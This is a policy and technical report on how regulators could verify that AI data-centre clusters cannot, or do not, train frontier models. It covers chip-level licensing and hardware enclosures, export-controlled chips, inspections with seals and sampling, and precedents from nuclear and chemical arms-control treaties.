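Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, proposed the "fixed set" that Scher and Thiergart adapted in 2024. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how it would work. The manufacturer assembles chips into a pod and authorises each chip to use fast links only with the others in the pod. A root of trust, a protected circuit that holds secret keys, protects the list of authorised chips. If a chip detects altered firmware or an unauthorised neighbour, it stops working. Traffic leaving the pod can use only a low-bandwidth channel.

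The bandwidth of that channel matters a great deal. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) traces one proposed limit, less than 1 GB/s outside the pod, to a request for comment by the US export-control agency. If the limit applied to each chip, a rack of the example cluster could still send out 72 GB/s, enough to transmit the whole gradient of a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 in 19 seconds. This would roughly double the time needed for ordinary training with ten-second steps, but would hardly slow low-communication training.

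A fixed set also has practical problems. Chips in large clusters fail regularly, and nobody has worked out how to authorise replacements securely. Operators could also send data through a server's main processor instead of the restricted links, though more slowly. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* warns that a few compromised chips could carry averaged gradients between pods whose other chips all comply with the rule.

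A more flexible version gives every chip a cryptographic identity and a cap, which a regulator can raise or lower, on how many other chips it may exchange data with. Encrypting the links would enforce the cap, since chips without the right keys couldn't read each other's data. NVIDIA's H100 can encrypt one of its connections, and NVIDIA advertises encryption of NVLink for the GB200's generation. Even so, Ansari rates networking limits inside chips as speculative, the lowest of four grades, and limits in equipment outside the chips as achievable in the near term.

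Kulp and colleagues' other proposal, offline licensing, makes a chip stop or slow down unless it has a current licence. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, worked out a version that manufacturers could deliver as a firmware update:

1. The regulator issues a small file that names one chip, carries a serial number and grants a number of clock cycles. A cryptographic signature shows that the file is genuine.
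2. The chip checks the signature, its own identity and whether the serial number is higher than that of any licence it has used before.
3. It records the licence as used and adds the cycles to its allowance.
4. It counts down while it works, and at zero it halts until it finds another valid licence.

Petrie's example licence grants 10^15 cycles, which would last about six days at 1.8 billion cycles per second. According to Ansari, an unlicensed chip in RAND's version slows to 1% of its normal performance instead of stopping.

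The parties have to trust the regulator's signing key, the manufacturer's signing key, the meter and the memory that records used licences. Petrie thinks physical attacks would be hard to repeat on thousands of chips. A firmware flaw is more worrying because one attack could work on every chip running the same version, and an owner can keep the flaw by never installing the fix. Owners could also stockpile licences in case the regulator stops issuing them.

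The bigger difficulty for a certificate about training is that a count of clock cycles includes inference too. The example cluster would use up an allowance of 10^25 FLOP in 13 days of serving customers. A licence aimed at training would have to meter something that training uses far more of than inference does, such as data leaving the pod, and would then be a traffic cap enforced by the chip.

In April 2024, Petrie estimated that licensing firmware could reach existing chips within a year, since the H100 appears to have the necessary security features. Two years later, Ansari still listed hardware-enforced licensing as needing research and development.

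Firmware could instead try to recognise training and slow only that. NVIDIA attempted something similar in 2021, when it released a graphics card limited to about half speed when mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum, hoping to leave more cards for gamers. Within weeks NVIDIA mistakenly published software that lifted the limit. It tried again with later cards, but by May 2022 publicly available mining programs had restored their full speed. Training should be harder to single out than Ethereum mining, which was one fixed calculation, because training takes many forms and shares most of its operations with inference. Petrie expects licensing to be simpler than the mining limiter because a licence doesn't have to identify the workload.

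### A guard processor in a sealed case

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose a stronger basis for such rules, known as FlexHEG. Each accelerator shares a tamper-proof enclosure with a programmable processor. All data entering or leaving the accelerator passes through this processor, which can count, encrypt or block it. If somebody tries to open the enclosure, a detector erases the secret keys and permanently disables the accelerator, for example by blowing microscopic fuses.

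An agreed number of parties, say five governments out of seven, would have to sign every change to the rules. The processor would also need an update at regular intervals, such as every three months, and would block the accelerator without one. Owners might fear that each update would bring stricter rules, so Petrie and colleagues suggest that a chip could always return to a minimal set of rules that is permanently approved. Their example set contains only a maximum cluster size, which is close to what a training certificate needs.

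No party would have to trust the operator or any single government, but all would have to trust the enclosure and the factory that made it. The design would be open source so that the parties could audit it. The time an operator would need to undo the limit depends on how hard it is to open thousands of enclosures without setting off the detectors. The signatories could lift the limit with one update.

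In 2024 Petrie and colleagues expected flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) to take several years to develop. A prototype under way at the time used off-the-shelf parts costing less than $5,000 per unit and wasn't intended to meet all their security requirements. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a follow-up report, argues that the system would be most useful if it could be deployed by 2027. That date looks optimistic, since Ansari still placed FlexHEG in the research stage in April 2026. Ansari also noted that nobody had published how much performance an accelerator loses when a second processor handles all its traffic.

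*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends first making chips tamper-evident, so that interference leaves permanent marks that occasional inspections can find. This intermediate step might be enough for a declared site. CNAS estimates that leading firms could achieve adequate hardware security in 18 months to four years. Ansari reports that it would take a further four years before enough of the new chips were in use.

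Designers could also enforce the rule at many points across the chip. Ansari describes a proposal by Petrie for 10,000 small security blocks, each controlling a piece of essential circuitry and requiring its own valid licence. Together they would take up less than 1% of an H100, and an attacker would have to defeat thousands of them on every chip. This is probably the hardest of the licensing designs to undo, but it needs new chips.

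### The H800 and the H20

US export controls have provided the only large-scale experience with chips made deliberately worse for training. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of chips that could both exchange at least 600 GB/s with other chips, not counting memory, and score at least 4,800 on a measure of arithmetic speed. That measure is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. Manufacturers could avoid the rule by reducing either value below its threshold.

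NVIDIA's H800 was an H100 with the bandwidth of NVLink, its connection to other GPUs, cut from 900 to 400 GB/s. It was still as fast as the H100 at the arithmetic that AI uses.

| | H100 | H800 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic, TFLOP/s | 989 | 989 | 148 |
| Score under the export rule | 15,824 | 15,824 | 2,368 |
| Memory bandwidth, TB/s | 3.35 | 3.35 | 4.0 |
| NVLink bandwidth, GB/s | 900 | 400 | 900 |

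The Chinese company DeepSeek then trained DeepSeek-V3, the base model for DeepSeek-R1, on 2,048 H800s. According to its technical report, the model has 37 billion active weights per token and was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per weight per token, that comes to 3.3×10^24 FLOP. Pretraining took 2.66 million GPU-hours, or about 54 days.

DeepSeek did have to work around the narrower links. It restricted each token to experts (specialised parts of the model) on at most four servers, overlapped communication with calculation and set aside 20 of each GPU's 132 processing units (15%) for moving data. A similar run on H100s would also have needed some units for this. DeepSeek's results don't allow a precise estimate of how much the reduced bandwidth hampered training, but it clearly came nowhere near making training impractical.

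The 2022 threshold was far too high to prevent training, so the H800 is not evidence that bandwidth limits can't work. The chip kept 200 GB/s in each direction, over 100,000 times each chip's share of the cap that Lucid Computing proposes for a rack. The reduction also applied to links inside a server, while the network between servers still gave each GPU 50 GB/s.

In October 2023 the US government dropped the bandwidth condition. The new rule covered any chip with a score of 4,800 or more, and some lower-scoring chips with high enough performance for their area. It also created a second tier of restricted chips starting at 2,400. NVIDIA responded with the H20, which scored 2,368. US licensing policy for the H20 has changed several times since.

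The H20 has about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed but more memory bandwidth, so how the two chips compare depends heavily on the kind of work. To generate a token, a chip reads the model's weights from memory and performs two operations with each, or 2B operations if it answers B requests at once. A 16-bit weight takes up two bytes, so this is B operations per byte. The H100 can perform about 295 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, so it spends part of its time waiting for memory when it handles fewer than about 295 requests at once. For the H20, this threshold is 37 requests.

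The H20 can generate text about 20% faster than an H100 when handling fewer than 37 requests at once, but it is nearly seven times slower with more than 295. Long conversations improve the H20's relative speed, because the chip also has to read each conversation's stored results. Pretraining and reading prompts both process thousands of tokens at once, so the H20 is nearly seven times slower at both.

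A sevenfold cut in speed makes training more expensive but doesn't prevent it, because an operator can buy more chips. At the same efficiency, 2,048 H20s would need about a year to repeat DeepSeek-V3's pretraining, while 13,700 would finish in the original 54 days. If the example cluster had 10,008 H20s instead of its GB200s, it would reach 10^25 FLOP in 195 days with 16-bit arithmetic, or 98 days with 8-bit. Reaching 10^26 FLOP would take more than five years with 16-bit arithmetic, or nearly three with 8-bit. The H20 restricts reinforcement learning even less, because that involves generating answers, which the chip does well.

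Chip designers could make the difference larger by cutting other parts. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) simulated an NVIDIA A100 with various resources reduced to an eighth. Shrinking the L2 cache, a shared on-chip memory, slowed prompt reading by up to 80% and left text generation almost unaffected. Adding delay to the same cache had the opposite effect. The mechanisms are meant to slow a misbehaving AI system while it runs, and Ma and Forzani did not test training. But pretraining relies on the same large multiplications as prompt reading, so a permanently small cache would probably slow it too. The size of the slowdown is uncertain because programmers could adapt their software to the smaller cache.

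Both approaches cut the chip's arithmetic capacity to slow training, which also slows the reading of prompts, because reading a prompt is nearly the same calculation as the first half of a training step, in which the model makes its predictions. An operator whose customers send long documents would lose most of the chip's value, while one who mainly generates long answers would lose much less.

### Chips designed for inference

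Unlike inference, training also needs enough memory to hold the training state, enough numerical precision to make very small changes to the weights, and the ability to overwrite those weights in software. Companies have built inference chips that lack each of these to some degree, usually to save money or gain speed.

Groq's processors have little memory capacity because they keep a model's weights in fast memory on the chip (SRAM) instead of in separate memory stacks. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the bandwidth as roughly 80 TB/s, more than 20 times that of an H100, and the capacity as only hundreds of megabytes. Groq's first-generation chip holds 230 MB, so serving DeepSeek-R1 in 8-bit precision takes about 2,900 chips, and holding the model's training state would take between 23,000 and 47,000.

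A cluster of 10,008 such chips could therefore serve three copies of DeepSeek-R1 but couldn't train it using on-chip memory alone. That memory could hold the training state of a model with up to about 290 billion weights, before allowing for intermediate results. Groq rates the chip at 188 TFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, so at 40% utilisation the cluster would pass 10^25 FLOP in about five months. That utilisation is probably generous for hardware and software that Groq designed for inference. Still, the chips are programmable and can do the necessary multiplications, so they can train models, though badly.

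An operator might get around the shortage of memory the way Cerebras does. Its wafer-sized chip also relies on SRAM, with a capacity of tens of gigabytes. Cerebras has trained language models with up to 13 billion weights on these chips by keeping the weights in separate memory units and streaming them in as needed. A certificate based on small on-chip memory would therefore also have to limit memory elsewhere in the building. An honest operator would lose some flexibility, because every model has to be spread over many chips and a small site may not be able to serve a large model at all.

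A chip can also be limited to low-precision arithmetic. Google's first TPU, in use from 2015, multiplied only 8-bit integers, and Google used it only for inference. Gradients are often too small for 8-bit integers to represent. But researchers have since trained networks mostly with integer arithmetic, and DeepSeek-V3 used 8-bit floating-point numbers for much of its training. Limiting precision seems likely to become less effective at preventing training as methods improve.

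The Canadian company Taalas goes furthest, by building a model's weights into the circuit. Its first chip, announced in February 2026, contains Llama 3.1 8B, and Taalas says it generates about 17,000 tokens per second for a single user. Software can't overwrite those weights, so the chip can't use them to pretrain a new model, however long it runs. This is one of the few cases in which it seems justified to claim that a chip can't train large models.

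The claim is narrower than it might appear. Taalas's chip accepts LoRA adapters, which it keeps in ordinary memory. An operator could train adapters on other hardware and load them onto the chip. Training them on the chip itself may also be possible, because methods such as MeZO, published in 2023, fine-tune a model using only the calculations needed for inference. They try small random changes and record which ones help. The chip could also supply training data for other machines. At 17,000 tokens per second, it would produce about 1.5 billion tokens a day.

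Operators who use these chips give up nearly all their flexibility. Taalas says it can put a new model into silicon in about two months by changing only two layers of the chip, but the customer then has to buy and install new hardware. If somebody discovers a dangerous flaw in the model, an adapter might not be enough to correct it. Large models also need many chips. At 8 billion weights per chip, one copy of DeepSeek-R1 would need 84. Taalas also had to store its first model's weights at such low precision that the answers got somewhat worse. These limits may be acceptable to an operator who wants to serve one established model for years, but most operators of large clusters replace their models far more often.

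### Checking that a chip matches its design

All of this depends on the chips being what the operator says they are, which attestation can partly verify. Ansari describes how keys fused into an H100 at the factory let it sign a report on its firmware, which another processor can check. If nobody has extracted the key, the report can establish which chip is running which firmware, but not that the circuits are free of undisclosed features.

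Speed tests have a similar limitation. If a chip performs 148 TFLOP/s in a test, the verifier knows that it can do at least that much, but it might do more with different firmware. This is a concern for chips like the H800 and H20, which are versions of the H100 with parts disabled, because the verifier needs to know whether the manufacturer disabled those parts permanently. In 2009, owners of some three-core AMD processors found that they could switch on a fourth core that AMD had disabled.

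To rule out hidden features, a laboratory can take a chip apart and compare electron microscope images of it with the design files. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner and colleagues tested this method on four types of chip, with 40 small mismatches introduced between the design files and the finished chips. The method found 37 and missed three, all on the most modern chip, which used 28-nanometre technology. The GB200 uses a much finer process, described as 4-nanometre, and has 208 billion transistors in each GPU, so a complete comparison would be far harder. The method also requires the manufacturer to hand over its design files, which are among its most valuable secrets.

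Large features are easier to check than small ones. A laboratory can count memory stacks and network connections, or measure the area used for SRAM, without examining every transistor. It should therefore be easier to confirm that a chip has little memory, or that its weights sit in fixed wiring, than that a security circuit has no back door. Because FlexHEG depends on its security circuit, Petrie and colleagues would also monitor the supply chain, including by random inspections. It helps that fewer than two dozen factories worldwide could make advanced chips in 2023, according to Ansari.

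Since laboratory examination usually destroys the chip, a verifier can examine only a sample. The size of the sample depends on how many chips a cheating operator would have to replace or alter. If a cluster's certificate rests on slow arithmetic, cheating helps only when a large share of the chips are faster than declared. If half are, a random sample of five has a 97% chance of including at least one. If the certificate rests on a fixed set, the verifier must test many more chips, because altering one chip per rack, or 139 out of 10,008, could be enough to connect the pods. The verifier would have to destroy more than 200 chips to have a 95% chance of finding an altered one.

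## How inspectors confirm a physical limit

Suppose the operator of the example cluster has removed the fast network between its 139 racks and left each rack one slow connection with a limiter set to 1 MB/s. A verifier has to establish that this is true of the whole building and stays true. There seems to be no public account of such an inspection at an AI data centre. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could begin immediately if the operator let them in, because counting chips and installing cameras needs no new technology. Lucid Computing also calls for inspections but leaves a full analysis of physical security for later. Much of the procedure therefore has to come from ordinary engineering and arms control.

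### The first visit

The operator first gives the inspectors a floor plan, a list of racks and serial numbers, and a diagram of every cable. The inspectors then compare the building with these documents. A full count means opening all 2,502 compute trays, each holding four GPUs. At ten minutes per tray, ten inspectors would need about 42 hours. A week's work is practical for the first visit, and worthwhile because later visits only have to check for changes from what the inspectors recorded then.

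Inspectors also have to look for chips outside the declared racks. The electricity meter is little help in finding a small number of them, since one extra rack would add only 0.7% to the site's 20 megawatts, so inspectors have to walk through every room with enough power and cooling to run a rack. Scher and Thiergart recommend housing AI chips apart from other computing, because mixing the two would make power readings harder to interpret, and away from sensitive military sites, where a government would be reluctant to admit foreign visitors.

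Inspectors must next trace each cable from the rack to its other end, because a limiter at the exit of the building would not restrict traffic on a cable between two neighbouring racks. Network taps have the same weakness. Cankaya requires all traffic entering or leaving a machine to pass through at least one tap, and warns that a tap high up in the network misses traffic between machines further down. Copper carries fast signals only three to five metres, so a hidden copper link can only connect racks that are close together, but optical fibre can run anywhere under the floor. Scher and Thiergart would also monitor the supply chain for network equipment, in case somebody modifies an approved slow cable to carry more data.

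Pods can also connect wirelessly. Scher and Thiergart point out that 500 megabits per second, about the speed of a 5G phone and more than 60 times the limiter's cap, could be enough for a pod to join a distributed training run. They suggest putting each pod in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. Inspectors can also look for hidden radio parts while they have the trays open.

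Inspectors should also count the storage drives. Lucid Computing's reference pod has only 4 TB of fast storage, and a single modern server drive can hold several times as much. Drives can also be used to move data between racks without a network. Carrying a 30 TB drive from one rack to another once a day transfers an average of 347 MB/s. But training would need more frequent exchanges. If the racks exchanged updates every 500 steps of ten seconds each, technicians would have to visit all 139 racks every 83 minutes, which would be obvious on camera.

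To test the limiter, inspectors connect their own traffic generator on the rack side and their own meter on the other side, then try to send as much data as the cable can carry. With a cap of 1 MB/s averaged over a minute, no more than 60 MB should get through in any minute. They repeat the test in both directions, with large and small packets, and while the limiter restarts. A well-designed limiter blocks all traffic when it loses power, so the operator can't bypass the cap by unplugging the limiter.

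Inspectors can measure for themselves how much data passes the limiter. This is better evidence than having the operator attempt a training run to show how slow it is, which would prove little because an operator can easily make a run slow on purpose.

### Seals, cameras and repairs

After the tests, the inspectors put seals on the limiters, the cable ends and the rack doors. A seal shows whether somebody has been in, though it doesn't keep them out. It has to be hard to copy, because otherwise an intruder could replace a broken seal with a fake. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, has long used metal caps with random scratches on the inside. It photographs the scratches before an inspector attaches the cap and checks them against the photograph when the cap comes back.

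Cameras record what happens between visits. The verifier needs to supply them and protect the recordings cryptographically, or the operator could play back old footage. The UN Scientific Advisory Board also describes power meters and bandwidth monitors that detect tampering and report their readings remotely, with evidence that nobody has interfered with them.

Repairs will complicate inspection. When Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B on about 16,000 GPUs, it recorded 220 interruptions from faulty GPUs or GPU memory in 54 days. At that rate, the example cluster would have two or three such interruptions a day. Many faults need only a restart, but technicians would still break seals regularly, and a verifier who gets used to broken seals will stop treating them as warnings. One answer is to require technicians to open racks only on camera, use replacement parts that inspectors have already checked,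 and apply a new numbered seal. Inspectors would then open every repaired rack on their next visit.

### Readings from the operator's software

A verifier can't rely on traffic readings sent by the operator, like those in the Azure prototype. The operator could change the numbers in the monitoring program, the operating system or the network card's firmware, or resend last month's figures. A digital signature doesn't solve this, because it shows only that somebody with the right key signed the numbers.

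Hardware attestation makes some of these tricks harder, but even untampered software reports only on the network cards it monitors. A second card with its own cable would not appear in the readings, so someone would have to look inside the machine to find it.

The readings should never be the only evidence for a limit, but they still have some use. They take almost no effort to collect, and a reading that contradicts the verifier's own meter is evidence of cheating.

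### A limiter that both sides can trust

The verifier fears that the operator has hidden a command in the limiter to lift the cap, while the operator fears that the verifier's limiter will copy the operator's data or shut down its service. For network taps, Cankaya expects both sides to worry about supply-chain tampering, malicious firmware and physical interference on site. Much the same concerns apply to limiters.

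Lucid Computing proposes that both sides design the device together, perhaps with an independent mediator, using open standards and ordinary parts from several suppliers. A limiter suits this approach because its job is simple. It never needs to read the data, so the operator can encrypt everything before it reaches the device. Hidden messages are also less of a problem than for a tap that records traffic, because hidden data still counts towards the cap, except for the small amount that someone can encode in packet timing.

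With an open design, both sides know what the limiter should be, but they also have to check that the finished devices match it. The parties could order 278 limiters for the 139 racks, choose half at random to install and take the rest apart. If the manufacturer had altered five of the 278, there would be a 97% chance of finding at least one among those taken apart. The extra devices would cost little compared with the racks, which sell for millions of dollars each.

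Lucid Computing briefly mentions another option, which is to install two limiters in series, one made by each side. Data has to pass through both, so the lower cap always applies, and the verifier needs to trust only its own device. But either device can interrupt the service, through a fault or on purpose. The parties would need to agree in advance how quickly a replacement must arrive and what happens to the rack until then.

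The operator may still worry about what the verifier's device sends out. For taps, Cankaya suggests putting a passive optical splitter on the device's output, which gives the operator a copy of every bit the verifier receives. The two sides can then use a processor that only the verifier trusts, instead of having to create a supply chain that both trust.

Experts disagree about how hard it would be to make verification hardware that rival governments accept. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". These estimates cover all kinds of verification hardware, much of which has to report on the computation itself, so a device that only counts bytes should be among the easier cases.

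### How many racks to open

On later visits the inspectors can check every seal but open only a random sample of racks. Suppose the operator has altered 14 of the 139 racks and the inspectors open 28, which would take the same ten people about a day. They miss the alterations only if all 14 are among the 111 racks they leave closed. The probability of this is

(111 × 110 × … × 98) ÷ (139 × 138 × … × 126) ≈ 0.036,

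so they find at least one altered rack with a probability of about 96%.

A patient operator would alter fewer racks. The table shows how long different numbers of altered racks would take to reach 10^25 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic if they worked together with no loss of efficiency.

| Altered racks | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP | Chance of finding one by opening 28 | Racks to open for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
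| 14 | 128 days | 96% | 26 |
| 5 | about a year | 68% | 62 |
| 3 | 20 months | 49% | 88 |
| 1 | nearly 5 years | 20% | 133 |

Slow cheating gives inspectors more chances to catch it. If five racks stay altered for a year and inspectors open a new sample of 28 racks on each visit, they have a 97% chance of finding at least one of the five within three visits.

These figures assume that an inspector always recognises an altered rack. If inspectors overlook one in five, the chance of finding at least one of 14 altered racks in a sample of 28 falls from 96% to about 92%. Inspectors also have to choose the racks at random and on site. An operator who knows the list in advance can prepare those racks, and one who can declare a rack closed for maintenance can keep it out of the sample.

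### How often to return

Suppose the inspectors leave and the operator starts undoing the limit the same evening. Undoing it takes the reversal time R, and training up to the forbidden scale then takes a time T on the unrestricted cluster. To interrupt the run, the inspectors have to come back after an interval I that is shorter than the two together:

I < R + T.

Reconnecting all 10,008 GPUs by hand takes a team of 20 about 17 hours, as estimated earlier. With that reversal time, the longest safe intervals for the example cluster are:

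| Forbidden scale | 16-bit arithmetic | 8-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 days | 1.3 days |
| 10^25 FLOP | 13.6 days | 7 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | 129 days | 65 days |

Monthly visits are enough to protect a threshold of 10^26 FLOP but not one of 10^25, which the cluster reaches after 13 days of training. They would be enough for the lower threshold if reversing the limit took more than 17 days, or more than 24 days if the operator used 8-bit arithmetic. Reversal might take that long if the operator had sold its network switches and had to order new ones, but the verifier would have to be sure the operator had no switches stored elsewhere. A large crew could also shorten the reversal, since a hundred technicians could reconnect the cables in about three and a half hours.

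The formula also assumes that the operator trains in one stretch. An operator who knows the date of the next visit could save the half-trained model, restore the limit just before the visit and resume training afterwards. If visits were weekly, and undoing and restoring the limit took 17 hours each, the cluster could train for more than five and a half days a week and reach 10^25 FLOP in the third week, yet inspectors would find the limit in place at every visit. Predictable visits would therefore have to be less than 34 hours apart, the time it takes to undo and restore the limit.

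Inspectors have a strong reason to arrive without notice, but if they come on random days, once a month on average, they have only a 37% chance of arriving during an uninterrupted 10^25 FLOP training run, which takes 13.6 days. For a 95% chance, they would have to come about every five days on average, or every three days if the operator uses 8-bit arithmetic. Few governments would accept foreign inspections that often, and most verifiers couldn't pay for them.

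A large cluster with a short reversal time needs cameras and remote monitors. A verifier who checks the footage every day would notice within a day if technicians were reconnecting racks, and could respond before a training run got far. Monthly visits could then be enough, mainly to confirm that the cameras, seals and limiters are genuine.

### Converted Trident launchers and bombers

Governments have previously certified that a machine can no longer do something. The 2010 New START treaty between the United States and Russia limited each side to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and to 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers. A country could remove a launcher or bomber from the count by converting it.

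According to *New START ABA*, the US government's article-by-article analysis of the treaty, a conversion had to make the item incapable of launching a missile or carrying nuclear arms, and the other side had to be able to confirm the result. The first conversion of each type required an on-site exhibition. In the treaty's first year, for example, the United States showed Russia that its B-1B bombers could no longer carry nuclear arms, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. After converting launchers on a submarine, a country had to make the submarine available for inspection at its base for 30 days. A country could use a new conversion method while the two sides were still discussing whether it worked.

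The United States disabled four of the 24 launch tubes on each of its 14 Trident submarines, 56 in all, and converted 41 B-52H bombers to carry only conventional weapons. *New START controversies* (2018), a post on the independent research site Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, reports that technicians disabled the tubes, as its author understands it, by removing the gas generators that push the missile out and bolting the tube covers shut.

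In February 2018 the Russian Foreign Ministry said it could not confirm that the tubes and bombers were unfit for nuclear use, according to TASS's *Russia urges US to ensure that contested points on New START Treaty*. The Jersey Evening Post's *Russia challenges US compliance with nuclear arms treaty* (2018) reported that by October the ministry was complaining that the United States had not let it verify the conversions properly. The dispute mattered because the United States was close to the treaty's limit. The launchers and bombers in one State Department count add up to exactly 800. Including the contested tubes and bombers, and four training silos that Russia also wanted to count, would have brought the total to 901.

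The main objection to the converted tubes was that technicians could put the gas generators back. The United States replied that the treaty did not require conversions to be irreversible, and that Russia could keep checking the tubes for as long as the treaty was in force. *New START controversies* at first held that Russia probably had a point, because a tube that could still take a missile was an empty launcher. It softened this view because the treaty's protocol listed removing parts as an alternative to making the tube too small. It had no details of the bomber conversion but suggested that this was reversible too. A converted bomber may differ from an unconverted one only by a socket for arming the weapon and some equipment whose absence is hard to verify.

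The loose rules were meant to reduce cost and complexity. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020) says monitoring was cheaper and simpler than under the previous treaty, START. *New START controversies* notes that Russia itself had complained about the cost of conversion under START. The United States also worried about ambiguous conversions. The State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025) repeats a standing requirement to certify each year that conversions had caused no ambiguities that could defeat the treaty's purpose, or to list the Russian procedures that remained unclear.

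The two governments never settled the dispute. The pandemic stopped inspections in 2020, and Russia suspended the treaty in February 2023. It expired on 5 February 2026, as the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia* (2026) confirms. The American argument about the tubes relied on continued inspections, so it became much weaker when they ended. The Deep Cuts Commission's *New START's Uncertain Future* argues that each side could still count the other's launchers and bombers from a distance, but satellites can't show whether a gas generator is back inside a tube.

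Removing a cluster's fast network is much like removing the gas generator from a Trident tube, and a certificate that says only "unable to train" would lead to the same argument over whether the change can be reversed. The parties would have to write down how long reversal must take and who decides whether a demonstration is convincing. They should also agree that the certificate lapses if the visits stop. New START allowed each side 18 inspections a year, or about one every 20 days, across all the other's nuclear bases. Without cameras, the 10^25 threshold would require more frequent inspections than that for a single data centre.

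### The reactor core at Arak

Iran was building a heavy-water reactor at Arak that would have been well suited to producing plutonium for weapons. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, Iran agreed to remove the calandria, the reactor vessel that holds the fuel channels. It also had to fill the vessel's openings with concrete, so that the IAEA could verify that the vessel could not be used in a reactor again. In January 2016 the IAEA reported that Iran had done both.

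The concrete was a much clearer limit than the bolts on the Trident tubes, because inspectors could see it and removing it without ruining the vessel would have been very difficult. In 2019 Ali Akbar Salehi, then head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said on television that Iran had secretly bought replacements for the tubes it filled with concrete. Iran would have needed much more than spare tubes to build a working reactor, and Salehi may have been trying to impress a domestic audience. But if he was telling the truth, the IAEA had correctly certified that one vessel was useless while Iran kept part of what it needed to build another.

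For a data centre, the closest equivalent would be to destroy the fast network ports on every tray or permanently disable the corresponding circuits in the chips. To reverse this, the operator would have to replace trays or chips instead of plugging in cables, which could take months rather than hours. Few operators would agree to this, because it would destroy much of the equipment's resale value. Spare parts would also be a bigger problem than at Arak, because manufacturers sell network equipment and compute trays in large numbers, while reactor vessels are made to order. The certificate would therefore need an inventory of the operator's other sites and its recent purchases.

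Scher and Thiergart cite the American withdrawal from the Iran deal as the kind of political change that could end an agreement on interconnect limits. They think limits meant to last for decades would need something more permanent than network equipment.

### Converted chemical weapons plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires its members to destroy their chemical weapons factories but allows them to convert some to peaceful production with the other members' approval. Members declared 97 production facilities. They destroyed 74 and converted 23, under the supervision of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

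In a conversion, the owner has to destroy the specialised equipment and remove any features of the buildings that distinguish them from an ordinary chemical plant. OPCW inspectors watch this work, and the organisation's director-general then certifies that the conversion is complete. For the next ten years inspectors may enter the plant at any time and look at all areas and equipment. After that, the members decide what further checks are needed.

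Under the convention, a converted plant only has to be no easier to turn back into a weapons factory than any other peaceful plant that doesn't handle the most dangerous chemicals. The convention doesn't claim that the plant could never make weapons again. Inspectors can assess whether a plant meets this standard by comparing it with real factories.

When Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, members disagreed about how long it should take to restore a disabled production site. Syria proposed to disable 12 sites by welding the doors shut and building obstacles inside. In January 2014 the United States objected that Syria could undo this within days and that the convention required physical destruction. The OPCW's executive council agreed that summer on a plan to demolish seven hangars and permanently seal five underground structures. A cluster limited only by unplugged cables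 would fail the US test because its operator could quickly reconnect them.

The convention's comparison with ordinary plants could be useful for computers, but it would need a different baseline. An ordinary chemical plant needs a lot of work before it can produce nerve agents, whereas an ordinary AI data centre may already have everything it needs to train a frontier model. Certifying that a cluster is "no easier to convert than a typical inference cluster" could therefore mean very little. A better comparison would be with the time and money needed to obtain the same training capacity elsewhere, for example by renting it. If restoring the certified cluster takes longer than obtaining that capacity elsewhere, the operator has little reason to tamper with the seals.

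## Limits set by licence, contract and law

A government can forbid an operator to train frontier models on a cluster that is physically able to train them. The operator can then support only a claim that the cluster is not used for such training, and the value of that claim depends on who would notice a breach and what they could do about it. Such rules exist as conditions on export licences, terms in cloud contracts and duties to register clusters. Treaty drafters have proposed similar limits.

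### An export licence that allowed inference and forbade training

In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion rule. It set out how data-centre companies could become "validated end users", which would have made it easier for them to import large numbers of advanced chips. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* reproduces the conditions they had to accept.

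Paragraph 7 is unusually close to what a training certificate needs. Without permission from BIS, an approved company could not train a covered model, "in whole or in part", outside the United States and 18 allied countries. It also could not rent out computing power for such training to companies headquartered elsewhere. A covered model had unpublished weights and was trained with at least 10^26 operations. The company could still sell inference and could fine-tune a covered model using up to 25% of the operations used in its original training.

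Under that generous allowance, an operator could use another 1.25×10^26 FLOP to adjust a model that took as much compute as Grok 4. The example cluster would take 160 days to do this in 16-bit arithmetic.

The conditions bound the company and its parents and subsidiaries. Every February and August, it had to report which chips it had in each facility. It also had to log usage, keep records for five years and let BIS audit its records and buildings. A company that broke the conditions could lose its status worldwide, and therefore its access to more chips. US export law adds prison terms of up to 20 years for wilful violations and civil fines of up to twice the value of the transaction. At $3 million per rack, the fine for the example cluster could exceed $800 million.

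One security condition, which resembled a physical limit, required operators to cap the output of every interface that gave access to a covered model's weights. If the weights could leak out within six months at the permitted rate, the operator could offer only a narrow, reviewed interface. A 671 GB model would leak out in six months at about 43 KB/s, a third of the strictest traffic cap proposed for a pod. But the condition was meant to prevent theft, and it didn't restrict the links between racks.

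### How anyone would notice a breach

Suppose the example cluster had been in India, outside the allied group, and its operator had started a forbidden run on 2 February, the day after a chip report was due. In 16-bit arithmetic, the run would have passed 10^26 FLOP around 10 June, seven weeks before the next report. The August report would have correctly listed the same 10,008 chips in the same building, because companies had to report the chips they owned but not how they used them.

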